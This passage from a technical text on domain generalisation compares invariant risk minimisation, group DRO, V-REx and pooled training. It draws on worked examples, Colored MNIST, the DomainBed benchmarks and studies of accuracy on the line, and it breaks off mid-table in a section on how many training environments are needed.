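The hospital example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose two training hospitals are equally large. The urgency score rises with severity in both, but the noise in the score has variance 0.25 in one and 1 in the other. Predictions are again linear in the cause z₁ and the score z₂, and the penalties are very strong.

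| Objective | Weight on the score | Error, precise scores | Error, noisy scores | Error, new hospital with reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 4.22 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3.31 |
| V-REx or IRM | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Group DRO effectively trains on the hospital with noisy scores, where the error is larger. V-REx drops the score because any use of it makes the two risks unequal. IRMv1 penalises the pooled model because its error would fall if its predictions were multiplied by 1.10 in the first hospital and by 0.92 in the second. Group DRO would also drop the score if it were reversed in one of the training hospitals. The main advantage of V-REx and IRM is that they can drop it even when the training hospitals differ only in how reliable the score is. However, dropping the score gives an error of 1.00 in hospitals where pooled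 training would give 0.24 or 0.53.

### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM uses a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but 10% in the test environment.

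Because of the flipped labels, a rule that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data. When shape and colour point to different labels, the colour rule is right in about 65% of cases, so the most accurate rule on the pooled data always follows colour. That rule is right 10% of the time in the test environment.

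| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The pooled network's 87.4% is above the 85% that any rule could reach on fresh images from the training environments, so it probably memorised some of the flipped labels. (The 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for pooled training on this dataset is an average over three choices of test environment, and in two of them colour still agrees with the label.)

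IRM came within about six points of the greyscale model without any instruction to ignore colour. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while those for pooled training were chosen arbitrarily. They repeated the comparison with squared error and 100 random settings for each method, and IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than pooled training. However, when they picked the IRM model that scored best on the training environments, as one would have to do in practice, its test loss was notably higher than that of always predicting zero.

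The result also depends on how the environments differ. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another coloured version of MNIST, with two colours per label, divided into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than pooled training with either division, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour would have predicted the label equally well in every training environment, and IRM would not have penalised relying on it.

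The case for invariance therefore depends on three premises. First, some useful relation between input and label must be the same in every environment, including the unseen ones. Second, the training environments must differ in every relation that might change in an unseen environment. Third, training must find a predictor that uses the stable relation, rather than another predictor that also satisfies the objective. Colored MNIST is constructed so that the first two premises hold.

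### When no stable relation exists

In the toy problem y = θx + ε, the slope θ differs between environments, so any representation that preserves x violates IRM's constraint. The only invariant predictor outputs zero for every x. Its expected error is 5.25, compared with 1.25 for the pooled slope of 2, so IRM can be much worse than ignoring the environments under posterior drift. With training slopes of 1 and 3, group DRO and V-REx both give the pooled slope of 2, so they do better than IRM here.

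*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) makes the same point about real applications. Invariance methods assume that the environment affects the label only through features of the case, such as the patient's actual disease. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the hospital affects the label directly, and in general no representation of the X-ray can remove that effect.

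Their alternative is to model the effect and then average over it. For a numerical label, the model is

y = g(x) + bₑ + noise,

where g is a neural network that all environments share and bₑ is an offset for environment e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. For a yes-or-no label, the offset shifts the log-odds. Training estimates g and the variance of the offsets together. In a new environment the offset is unknown, so the model averages over its possible values. For numerical labels, and for the choice between yes and no, the resulting prediction depends only on g(x). Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from a better g. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different disease rates, for instance, the offsets could account for the difference in rates, which would leave the network less reason to use each hospital's mark.

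In simulations where the environment shifted the label by a constant, this model came close to the lowest achievable risk, while pooled training, V-REx and especially IRM fell further behind as the shift grew. It also came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment of a Colored MNIST variant, and had the best accuracy on tissue images from hospitals left out of training.

The offset model's results on molecules may be weaker than they look. The task was to predict whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, with groups of structurally similar molecules as the environments. On four such tests, the model's accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 90.8%, always ahead of pooled training (64.9% to 81.0%) and IRM (65.3% to 86.2%). In two of the four, however, its accuracy was the same in every run to three decimal places, as would happen if it gave every molecule the same answer.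 On the test where it scored 86.6%, always answering "inactive" would score the same if 86.6% of the molecules were inactive. Giving every molecule an 86.6% probability of being inactive would then produce a Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.116, slightly better than the model's 0.120. Comparing the accuracies with the share of inactive molecules in each test would show whether the model gave every molecule the same answer.

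A single additive offset also captures only some of the ways environments differ. It fits hospitals with a higher or lower threshold for diagnosis, but not the toy problem, where the environment changes the slope. Slavutsky and Blei acknowledge this limit. They aim for low average risk over new environments, whereas IRM is meant to protect against the worst one. Someone worried about a rare reversed hospital might therefore still prefer IRM.

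A stable relation need not be causal. Arjovsky and colleagues connect stability to causation by allowing environments to change anything except the expected label given its direct causes. Under that assumption, only a predictor built on the direct causes is safe. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which less can change between environments. The label depends on ten binary causes and some noise. Another feature, W, tracks that noise almost perfectly in training but not in the new environment. A third kind of feature, Z, is a consequence of the label. In every environment, Z equals the label 90% of the time and W otherwise.

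| Predictor uses | Error, training environment 1 | Error, training environment 2 | Error, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A symptom that follows from a disease in the same way everywhere can be a better basis for diagnosis than the disease's causes. Whether the symptom is safe to use depends on what may change in future environments, and the training data alone are not enough to determine that.

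### Shortcuts that survive the comparison

Two training environments were enough to show that the urgency score and the colour of the digits were unreliable, but each of those problems had only one unreliable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses problems with more than one. In its model, the label is +1 or −1, and the features are either stable or unstable. Stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Unstable features are normally distributed around a mean that depends on both the label and the environment. The observed input is a mixture of all the features, and the learner has unlimited data from each training environment.

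When the mixture is linear, the IRM solution uses only the stable features if there are more training environments than dimensions of the unstable features, except in degenerate cases. If the number of environments is equal to or smaller than the number of those dimensions, the solution also relies on unstable features.

The reason is that several shortcuts can cancel out each other's variation. Suppose the shortcuts are the urgency score and the length of the doctor's notes, each with noise of variance 1. In one hospital, the average score is 2 for ill patients and −2 for healthy ones, while the average note length (suitably scaled) is 1 and −1. In the other hospital, these figures are swapped. The sum of the two features then averages 3 for ill patients and −3 for healthy ones in both hospitals, with the same noise. Because its relation to the diagnosis is the same in both, the sum passes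 IRM's test, and using it reduces the risk. In a new hospital where both shortcuts are reversed, the sum would be reversed too. Adding a third training hospital where both averages are 1 and −1 would make the sum fail the test, since no combination of the two features keeps the same relation to the diagnosis in all three.

IRM may even select a predictor that relies on shortcuts, or unstable features, instead of the real signal. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few environments, some predictor meets IRM's constraint using unstable features alone. That predictor also makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor whenever the combined unstable features separate the labels better than the stable features do. The paper extends these results to V-REx and similar objectives.

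This threshold is discouraging for images or text, which may have a great many unstable features, though it doesn't settle how many environments suffice in general. Kamath and colleagues show that far fewer can suffice when inputs have finitely many possible values. If the probabilities vary smoothly enough with the hidden parameter (they must be analytic functions of it, a much stronger condition than continuity), almost any two environments identify everything that is invariant across the whole family. The two results are compatible because finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and two environments usually rule out all the wrong ones. With continuous inputs there are infinitely many combinations to rule out, and Kamath and colleagues' guarantee then requires a continuous range of training environments. Even that may not be enough if the probabilities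 are merely continuous in the hidden parameter.

Counting environments also ignores how much they differ. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity by a number D, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of an unstable feature among cases with the same stable features. For a linear model with normally distributed data, they find that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

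k(d − k) / (mD²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of stable ones and m the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data needed. In their model, if the relation between the label and the unstable features is the same in all training environments, no amount of data is enough. The formula also assumes that the environments differ in every unstable direction, and the condition they give for this requires at least d − k + 1 environments. That is one more than the number of unstable dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

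In simulated data, an algorithm correctly identified 20% of the stable features when D was 0.1 and 100% when D was 0.6. The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, and Waterbirds, where the task is to classify birds and the shortcut is the background. Their "high diversity" setting reduced the shortcut's shared bias from 0.9 to zero, which makes the shortcut less useful to any method. Pooled training's accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds. Group DRO's lead over pooled training shrank from 9 points to 2 on CelebA and from 11 to 3 on Waterbirds, and IRM's lead also shrank. These leads should have grown if diversity mainly helped methods that compare environments.

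### When training misses the stable predictor

The gradient penalty in IRMv1 is weaker than the constraint it replaces, and Kamath and colleagues show that this difference can matter. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, each predicting a label of +1 or −1. In their counterexample, shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is now the more reliable predictor, so this problem should be easier than the original.

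By symmetry, it is enough to consider predictors described by two numbers. The prediction has size p when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it has size q in the direction of the shape. If colour is wrong with probability c, the gradient penalty is zero when

p²(0.9 − 0.8c) + q²(0.1 + 0.8c) = p(0.9 − c) + q(c − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in c, so if they are equal for two values of c, they are equal for all values, and adding more environments rules out no more solutions. Besides p = q = 0, there are three solutions. The intended one, p = q = 0.8, ignores colour. Another is p = 0.956 and q = 0.294, and the last swaps these values. The solution with p = 0.956 has the lowest training loss, so a strong penalty leads to it. It depends on colour even more than the pooled solution does (p = 0.938, q = 0.446).

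This predictor violates the full IRM constraint. When shape and colour agree, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so the expected label given the prediction differs between them. IRMv1 misses this because it checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would lower the risk, and the errors at p and q offset each other.

In a test environment where colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 for full IRM, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for IRMv1, the gradient version. All three predictors choose the same label for every input, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits based on this setup, IRMv1 and pooled training had about the same test loss. IRMv1's predicted disadvantage was clearer with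 a network that processed shape and colour separately.

With limited data, random variation between samples also makes even a stable relation look slightly different in each environment, so enforcing the constraint exactly can leave only the predictor that always outputs zero. The penalty must be strong enough to remove shortcuts but weak enough to allow for this variation, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its strength.

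For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant but isn't. It uses only stable features on inputs that resemble the training environments, and behaves like the pooled model on all others. With 100 unstable dimensions, one version of it differs from the truly invariant predictor on fewer than four in a million training inputs, so the penalty is almost the same for both. In a sufficiently distant environment, it behaves like the pooled model on nearly all inputs, and if the shortcuts are strongly reversed there, nearly all its answers are wrong. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, and ordinary training might not find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them.

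According to Kamath and colleagues' summary of a 2021 analysis by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, IRM can have an advantage over pooled training only when the environments' inputs overlap substantially. The analysis also bounds the number of examples needed when the constraint has to hold only approximately, which partly addresses the problem of sampling noise. Under covariate shift, the unaltered input is by definition already an invariant representation, so a sufficiently flexible model has the same target under IRM as under pooled training. IRM can therefore outperform pooled training only if some features are related to the label differently in different environments.

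Better optimisation solves part of the problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, from 2020, recasts IRM as a game between the environments and looks for an equilibrium. This method matches or exceeds the original's accuracy, and its results vary much less between runs. But there may be limits to what any practical algorithm can do. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds the stable feature from a moderate amount of data but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that succeeded with similar data would also solve a sparse-recovery problem (finding the few relevant inputs among many) that they assume to be hard. They don't derive this new assumption from better-established ones. The result concerns the worst case, and they also list conditions under which fast methods work, for example when the correlation between shortcuts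 and the label visibly changes from one environment to the next.

Finally, there may be several stable predictors, and the best one in training may not be the best elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The other has a lower loss in the training environments, but its loss reaches almost 0.50 in the worst new ones. The difference is small, but it shows that finding an invariant predictor does not guarantee the lowest worst-case loss.

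### Shortcuts in text

The most favourable recent evidence for IRM comes from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a text classification study by Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026). They kept DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it, with either pooled training or IRMv1. The tasks were to judge whether a book review was helpful, identify the topic of a news article, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions.

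For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways. In the simplest, they inserted a token associated with the label before common words such as "the" and "of". The token matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test environment. The second shortcut came from a hidden common cause of the label and the inserted text, and the third from selecting examples in which an existing feature of the text matched the label.

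IRM was more accurate than pooled training on the reversed test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For book reviews with inserted tokens, IRM raised accuracy from 11.7% to 67.2%. On new data resembling the training environments, IRM was less accurate in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Its advantage on the reversed data tended to be larger when the training environments differed more, and it had no advantage when they were identical, as expected from the theory.

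These conditions are close to ideal for IRM. Each problem has one deliberate shortcut, the two training environments differ by design in the shortcut's strength, and the model is linear in fixed features. IRM's success with real language under these conditions is encouraging, but it gives little evidence of how well IRM would work on text with many unknown shortcuts or when every layer of a language model is trained.

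Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In a collection of biographies, gender correlates with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern for the test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.35% with pooled training to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where a model is more likely to rely on gender. On the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

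The other experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. IRM with a strong penalty raised accuracy on reviews with misleading names from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews and from 73.9% to 70.4% on the test set overall. A penalty one tenth as strong gave an overall accuracy of 74.5%, slightly above pooled training, but most of the sensitivity to names remained.

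In all these experiments, whoever built the environments already knew the shortcut and varied it between them. Grunenwald and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of language tasks that used existing groupings of the data as environments. One, the WILDS benchmark, found no consistent advantage for IRM over pooled training. The other treated genres of writing as environments for a reasoning task and found limited benefits from IRM. IRM did better when the researchers instead built environments with different amounts of a known bias.

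## Why pooled training is hard to beat on image benchmarks

On image benchmarks where the environments are existing groups of pictures, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, methods that compare environments rarely do much better than pooling the data. This could mean that pooling is a safe choice for a new environment, or that the benchmarks don't test the weaknesses of pooling.

### The DomainBed comparison

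By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them on different datasets with different networks and tuning rules. A reported gain could come from the method or from any of these choices, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that runs every method under the same conditions. The first version of their paper, from July 2020, covers nine algorithms, seven datasets and 45,900 trained networks. The version published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 networks.

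"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tested each algorithm by hiding one environment, training on the others and measuring accuracy on the hidden one. Each combination of algorithm and hidden environment was tried with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and the whole study was run three times. For the five datasets of real images, every method started from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet photos.

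In the 2020 version, pooled training averaged 67.0%. The other eight algorithms ranged from 65.5% for group DRO to 67.2% for CORAL, which pushes the features from different environments towards the same mean and covariance. IRM scored 66.0%. In the 2021 version, pooled training averaged 66.6% and CORAL was again the best, at 67.5%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude in the 2021 version of their paper that no algorithm beats pooled training by more than one point under any of their three tuning rules. But in their own results, CORAL beats it by 1.8 points (65.0% to 63.2%) under one of the rules. They found no statistically significant improvement over pooling, but they ran only three repetitions, which is few for detecting a difference of a point or two.

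Pooled training did well partly because it used a good network. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised its average accuracy on the five real-image datasets by about five points, a larger gain than any of the thirteen other algorithms achieved over pooled training. The near-ties also arise because many of the algorithms are pooled training plus a penalty, and the hyperparameter search can make the penalty so weak that they behave like pooled training.

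### Choosing settings without the test environment

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers must choose before training, such as the learning rate or the strength λ of IRM's penalty. With i.i.d. data, they can hold back some examples and keep the settings that do best on them. A new environment provides no such examples, so DomainBed compares three ways of choosing the settings.

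One way to select a model is to hold back 20% of each training environment and choose the model with the highest accuracy on all the held-back examples combined. This works if the new environment resembles the old ones. Another is to leave out each training environment in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the environments left out. This fits the two-level picture, in which all environments come from one distribution. The last is to choose using data from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark, but it shows roughly how much a better selection method could improve accuracy.

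The table gives pooled training's accuracy (%) under each rule in the 2020 version.

| Dataset | Environments | Held-back training data | Leave one environment out | Test environment (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 colour–label correlations | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 4 styles | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
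| Office-Home | 4 styles | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife cameras | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Pooled training's average varies by five points across rules, which is more than the averages of different algorithms vary under any one rule. Colored MNIST accounts for about four-fifths of the drop from 67.0% to 63.8%, and Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita together account for most of the rise to 68.9%.

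Leaving one environment out probably does so badly on Colored MNIST because there are only three environments. With one held back for the final test, each trial model trains on a single environment and is scored on the other. If colour predicts the opposite label there, a model that has learned to use colour scores below 50%, and the best-scoring settings are those under which the model learns almost nothing. The 2021 figure for pooled training under this rule, 36.7%, fits this explanation because it is the average of 10% (following colour where colour is usually wrong) and two scores of 50% (guessing).

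IRM is the clearest example of how much model selection can affect results. On Colored MNIST in the 2020 version, IRM scored 51.8% when models were selected on held-back training data. When they were selected on the test environment (the oracle), it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for pooled training. When colour agrees with the label in both training environments, using it improves accuracy on held-back training data, so selecting on that data favours models that use colour over those trained with a penalty strong enough to remove it. IRM's advantage is real, but obtaining it requires access to the test environment.

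Better selection would not have changed the overall result, though. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and pooled training 70.7%, even with oracle selection. The best algorithm, CORAL, led pooled training by only 0.3 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating a method as incomplete until it includes a procedure for choosing its settings. Test data can still influence the results through researchers' choice of which range of settings to search. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) raises this problem about DomainBed's own protocol and recommends testing each trained model on several unseen environments instead of one.

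### Stronger baselines and larger pretrained models

Later work improved a good deal on DomainBed's version of pooled training, mostly without using the environments. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) kept the pooled loss and changed the rest of the procedure. They trained until accuracy on held-back data stopped improving, then retrained on all the data. They also started from better pretrained weights and averaged the network's weights over the course of training. In the paper's December 2024 revision, these changes raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on the five real-image datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%. CORAL scored 64.5%, and the best earlier combination of methods scored 68.1%.

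ERM++ makes slight use of the environment labels, because each training batch contains equal numbers of images from every environment. Teterwak and colleagues tested a heavier use of the labels by training a separate specialist network for each environment, starting from a shared network, and then averaging the specialists' weights. This scored about two points higher than ordinary pooled training, but two points lower than averaging a single pooled network's weights over the course of training. They suggest that each environment may have had too little data for its specialist.

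The starting weights matter even more with newer networks. A vision transformer trained with ERM++ averaged 65.3% accuracy when it started from ImageNet weights, 76.9% from CLIP (trained on 400 million captioned images from the web) and 78.6% from DINOv2 (trained on 142 million images without captions). No algorithm in DomainBed changed accuracy as much as this change of starting weights did.

Ordinary pooled training is no longer hard to beat when models start from CLIP. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) uses the same five datasets to compare a dozen approaches that all start from the same open version of CLIP.

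| Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 71.5% |
| Pooled training | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8% |

Pooled training made CLIP worse by six points. It probably overwrote useful features while fitting the training environments, although the comparison used each method's recommended settings, and searching for new ones might have reduced the damage. CLIPood avoids this damage by keeping the network's weights and outputs close to those of the original CLIP. The other successful methods also stay close to the pretrained network or average weights during training, and none depends on comparing environments. CORAL, which does compare them, scored slightly below pooled training. The newer results therefore show that some methods beat ordinary pooled training, but they don't show a benefit from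 grouping the data by environment.

### One classifier may suit every environment

One explanation is that these datasets mostly contain covariate shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment probably gives little information about how images should be labelled. By Zhu and colleagues' theorem, an ideal pooled classifier then does as well without information about the environment as with it. The usual datasets also seem to cover only a narrow range of shifts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the creators of the NICO++ benchmark found this when they measured how inputs and labelling rules shift in earlier datasets.

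However, the covariate shift explanation concerns the best possible pooled classifier, and actual pooled training often falls far short of it. On Terra Incognita, pooled training from CLIP scored 39.0% at unseen camera sites, while a single classifier trained on all the sites, including the test site, scored 92.4%. Some of that gap may arise because the second classifier recognises backgrounds it saw in training. Still, one classifier can evidently do well at every site, and pooled training on three sites doesn't produce it. Covariate shift explains why a model may not need to know the environment, but it gives no reason why a better training method couldn't close the gap.

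Pooled training is also hard to beat on some datasets where shortcuts do change. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates shifts that bring new kinds of image from shifts in the correlation between some feature and the label. Several algorithms beat pooled training on Colored MNIST, an example of the second kind. On CelebA and NICO, which have more realistic images, no algorithm beat pooled training by a large margin, and IRM, the best on Colored MNIST, did not beat it at all.

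Pooled training leaves a lot of room for improvement on some image benchmarks. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports a method that beat it by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 points on CelebA. The method used a small number of unlabelled images from the test environment, which strict domain generalisation forbids. Most competing methods did poorly in these tests, and some were worse than pooled training.

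### Few training environments

Four of DomainBed's five real-image datasets have four environments each, so holding one out for testing leaves three for training. The other, DomainNet, leaves five. Both numbers are probably far below Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold for IRM.

If there are too few training environments, a method might make its features invariant across those environments but not across unseen ones. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found this pattern in many algorithms. It also found that errors were lower when the features were more invariant in the unseen environments, so aiming for invariance may be reasonable even when the training data are too limited to achieve it. In other cases, however, stronger invariance across all environments made the features less useful for classifying images from the unseen one.

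### What pretraining already covers

A test environment is only new if the pretrained network hasn't already learned from similar pictures. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, for copies of benchmark images. They found near-exact copies of 8% of a sample from Office-Home, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from VLCS or Terra Incognita. On PACS, CLIP scored 96.1% with no further training and 96.2% after ERM++ training on three of the four styles, so PACS is of little use for comparing ways of training on those styles. On Terra Incognita, ERM++ training raised CLIP's accuracy from 23.1% to 59.5%.

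Copies are only part of the problem, since a model can learn what sketches look like from other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that about 16 million images in a 200-million-image version of LAION, or at least 7.9%, are drawings, paintings or similar renditions. They trained CLIP on 57 million images filtered to contain only natural ones, and it did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP trained on the unfiltered data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between similarity and accuracy, because they changed the training data and observed the effect.

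The later study by Teterwak and colleagues divided test images by how well the original CLIP matched each image to its correct label. On well-matched images, CLIPood scored 84.7%, compared with 91.0% for a model whose training included the test environment. On poorly matched images, the scores were 57.1% and 75.8%. Much of both gaps comes from Terra Incognita, and without it they shrink to 0.4 points on well-matched images and 7.6 on poorly matched ones. Poorly matched images are harder in general, often because the object is small, but that should also affect the model trained on the test environment. The wider gap on these images therefore suggests that current methods generalise mainly to images that the pretrained model already matched well to their labels.

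Pretraining is a weaker explanation for the original DomainBed results. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions. ImageNet does cover photographs, and in the 2020 version of DomainBed, pooled training scored 97.8% on PACS photographs but only 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. Pretraining may therefore have made the photograph test easy, but it can't explain why other methods didn't beat pooled training on the sketches and cartoons.

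### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the unseen one. A 2021 paper by Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line". Formally, it holds for a set of models if there is a slope a and a small ε such that, for every model f,

|Φ⁻¹(A_seen(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(A_unseen(f))| ≤ ε.

A_seen and A_unseen are the accuracies in the seen and unseen environments, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When a is positive, improving accuracy in the old environments seems to be the best way to improve it in a new one, and pooled training does this. Many researchers have also taken the pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare.

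Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, disagree with that conclusion. They argue that the pattern appears because the test environments don't change the shortcuts enough to hurt a model that uses them. The earlier hospital example shows how this can happen. Pooled training on hospitals with precise urgency scores had an error of 0.2 there, compared with 1 for the model that ignored the score. In a new hospital where the score still rises with severity but its noise has variance s, the pooled model's error is

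0.04 + 0.64s.

If s is 1, four times the noise in training, the error is 0.68, and the model with the shortcut still performs better. The shortcut does harm only if s exceeds 1.5 or the scale is reversed. In a benchmark whose test hospital has s = 1, the model that relies on the shortcut would rank first in both the old and new hospitals, even though the distribution shift and the shortcut are both real.

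A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly requires a reliable test to reverse or greatly weaken the shortcut's correlation with the label. A medical case described in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) would meet this condition. In a set of lung images, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could do well on similar data but miss the patients who still need a diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading benchmarks, including datasets from DomainBed, and found accuracy on the line in most of them.

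Models with higher accuracy in the seen environments can do better on an unseen environment overall but worse on some of its images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the unseen environment for sets of images that showed this reversal. For chest X-rays from a hospital system left out of training, the correlation between seen and unseen accuracy across models was 0.86 on all the images but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them. Subsets with a clearly negative correlation made up about 30% of the test images in VLCS and 25% in Terra Incognita, but only 6% in PACS.

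A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models not used in the search. The negative correlations persisted, even when those models had different architectures. Random subsets still showed the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified.

These checks show that the subsets are not flukes, but they don't show that shortcuts cause them. Mislabelled images could also produce a negative correlation, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. The check on the most misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because there is little variation to correlate when nearly every model is wrong. Mislabelling could matter for VLCS, where Teterwak and colleagues discarded 12.41% of the images in a range of CLIP scores with many label errors.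 It is less likely to explain a subset that makes up 77% of a chest X-ray dataset. There, a difference in how hospitals decide what counts as a finding could have the same effect, but that would be posterior drift rather than a shortcut.

The correlation between accuracy on seen and unseen environments also depends on how the models are trained. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the correlation on a version of Colored MNIST was positive when few training labels were wrong, but negative when many were. Stopping training before the models had fitted the wrong labels made it positive again.

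### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These explanations are compatible, and accuracy on the line may largely result from the others. If one classifier suits every environment, or if pretraining has covered them all, a model that is more accurate in one environment will tend to be more accurate in the rest. Most comparisons change the dataset, the pretraining and the type of shift together, so they can't show how much each contributes.

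To test whether benchmarks have too few environments, one could keep the pretrained network and the total number of images fixed and divide the images among 3, 30 or 300 environments. If methods that compare environments overtook pooling as the number grew, this would show that the benchmarks have too few. To test whether pretraining hides a difference between the methods, one could take Mayilvahanan and colleagues' network trained on natural images, train one copy further with pooling and another with CORAL on several photographic environments, and test both on sketches. If CORAL did clearly better, but lost that lead when the experiment was repeated with ordinary CLIP, this would show that pretraining had been hiding a difference.

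Testing whether the benchmarks are misspecified requires test environments in which a known shortcut reverses, preferably because of a real event. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Researchers should then choose each method's settings twice, once with test data and once without. If methods that compare environments beat pooled training both times, the old benchmarks failed to show their value. If they win only with test data, as IRM does on Colored MNIST, the obstacle is choosing settings without it. If they lose even with test data, the training methods are inadequate, which seems the most likely explanation for the *OoD-Bench* results on CelebA and NICO.

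## How many environments are enough

For a model that has to work in new environments, the relevant sample size is the number of training environments, such as the 1,252 reviewers in the Amazon data. The toy problem shows how much results can depend on whether we collect more environments or more examples from each.

### Spending 1,000 examples

In the toy problem, y = θx + ε, the best pooled predictor uses the mean slope, which the learner has to estimate. With k environments and n examples from each, the least-squares estimate has a variance of

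(1 + 0.25/n)/k.

The 1 is the variance of the slopes and the 0.25 is the variance of the noise. More examples per environment reduce only the noise term. The table compares ways to allocate 1,000 labelled examples, and its last column assumes that slopes and noise are normally distributed.

| Environments × examples from each | Variance of the estimated mean slope | Standard error of the estimated variance of the slopes |
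|---|---|---|
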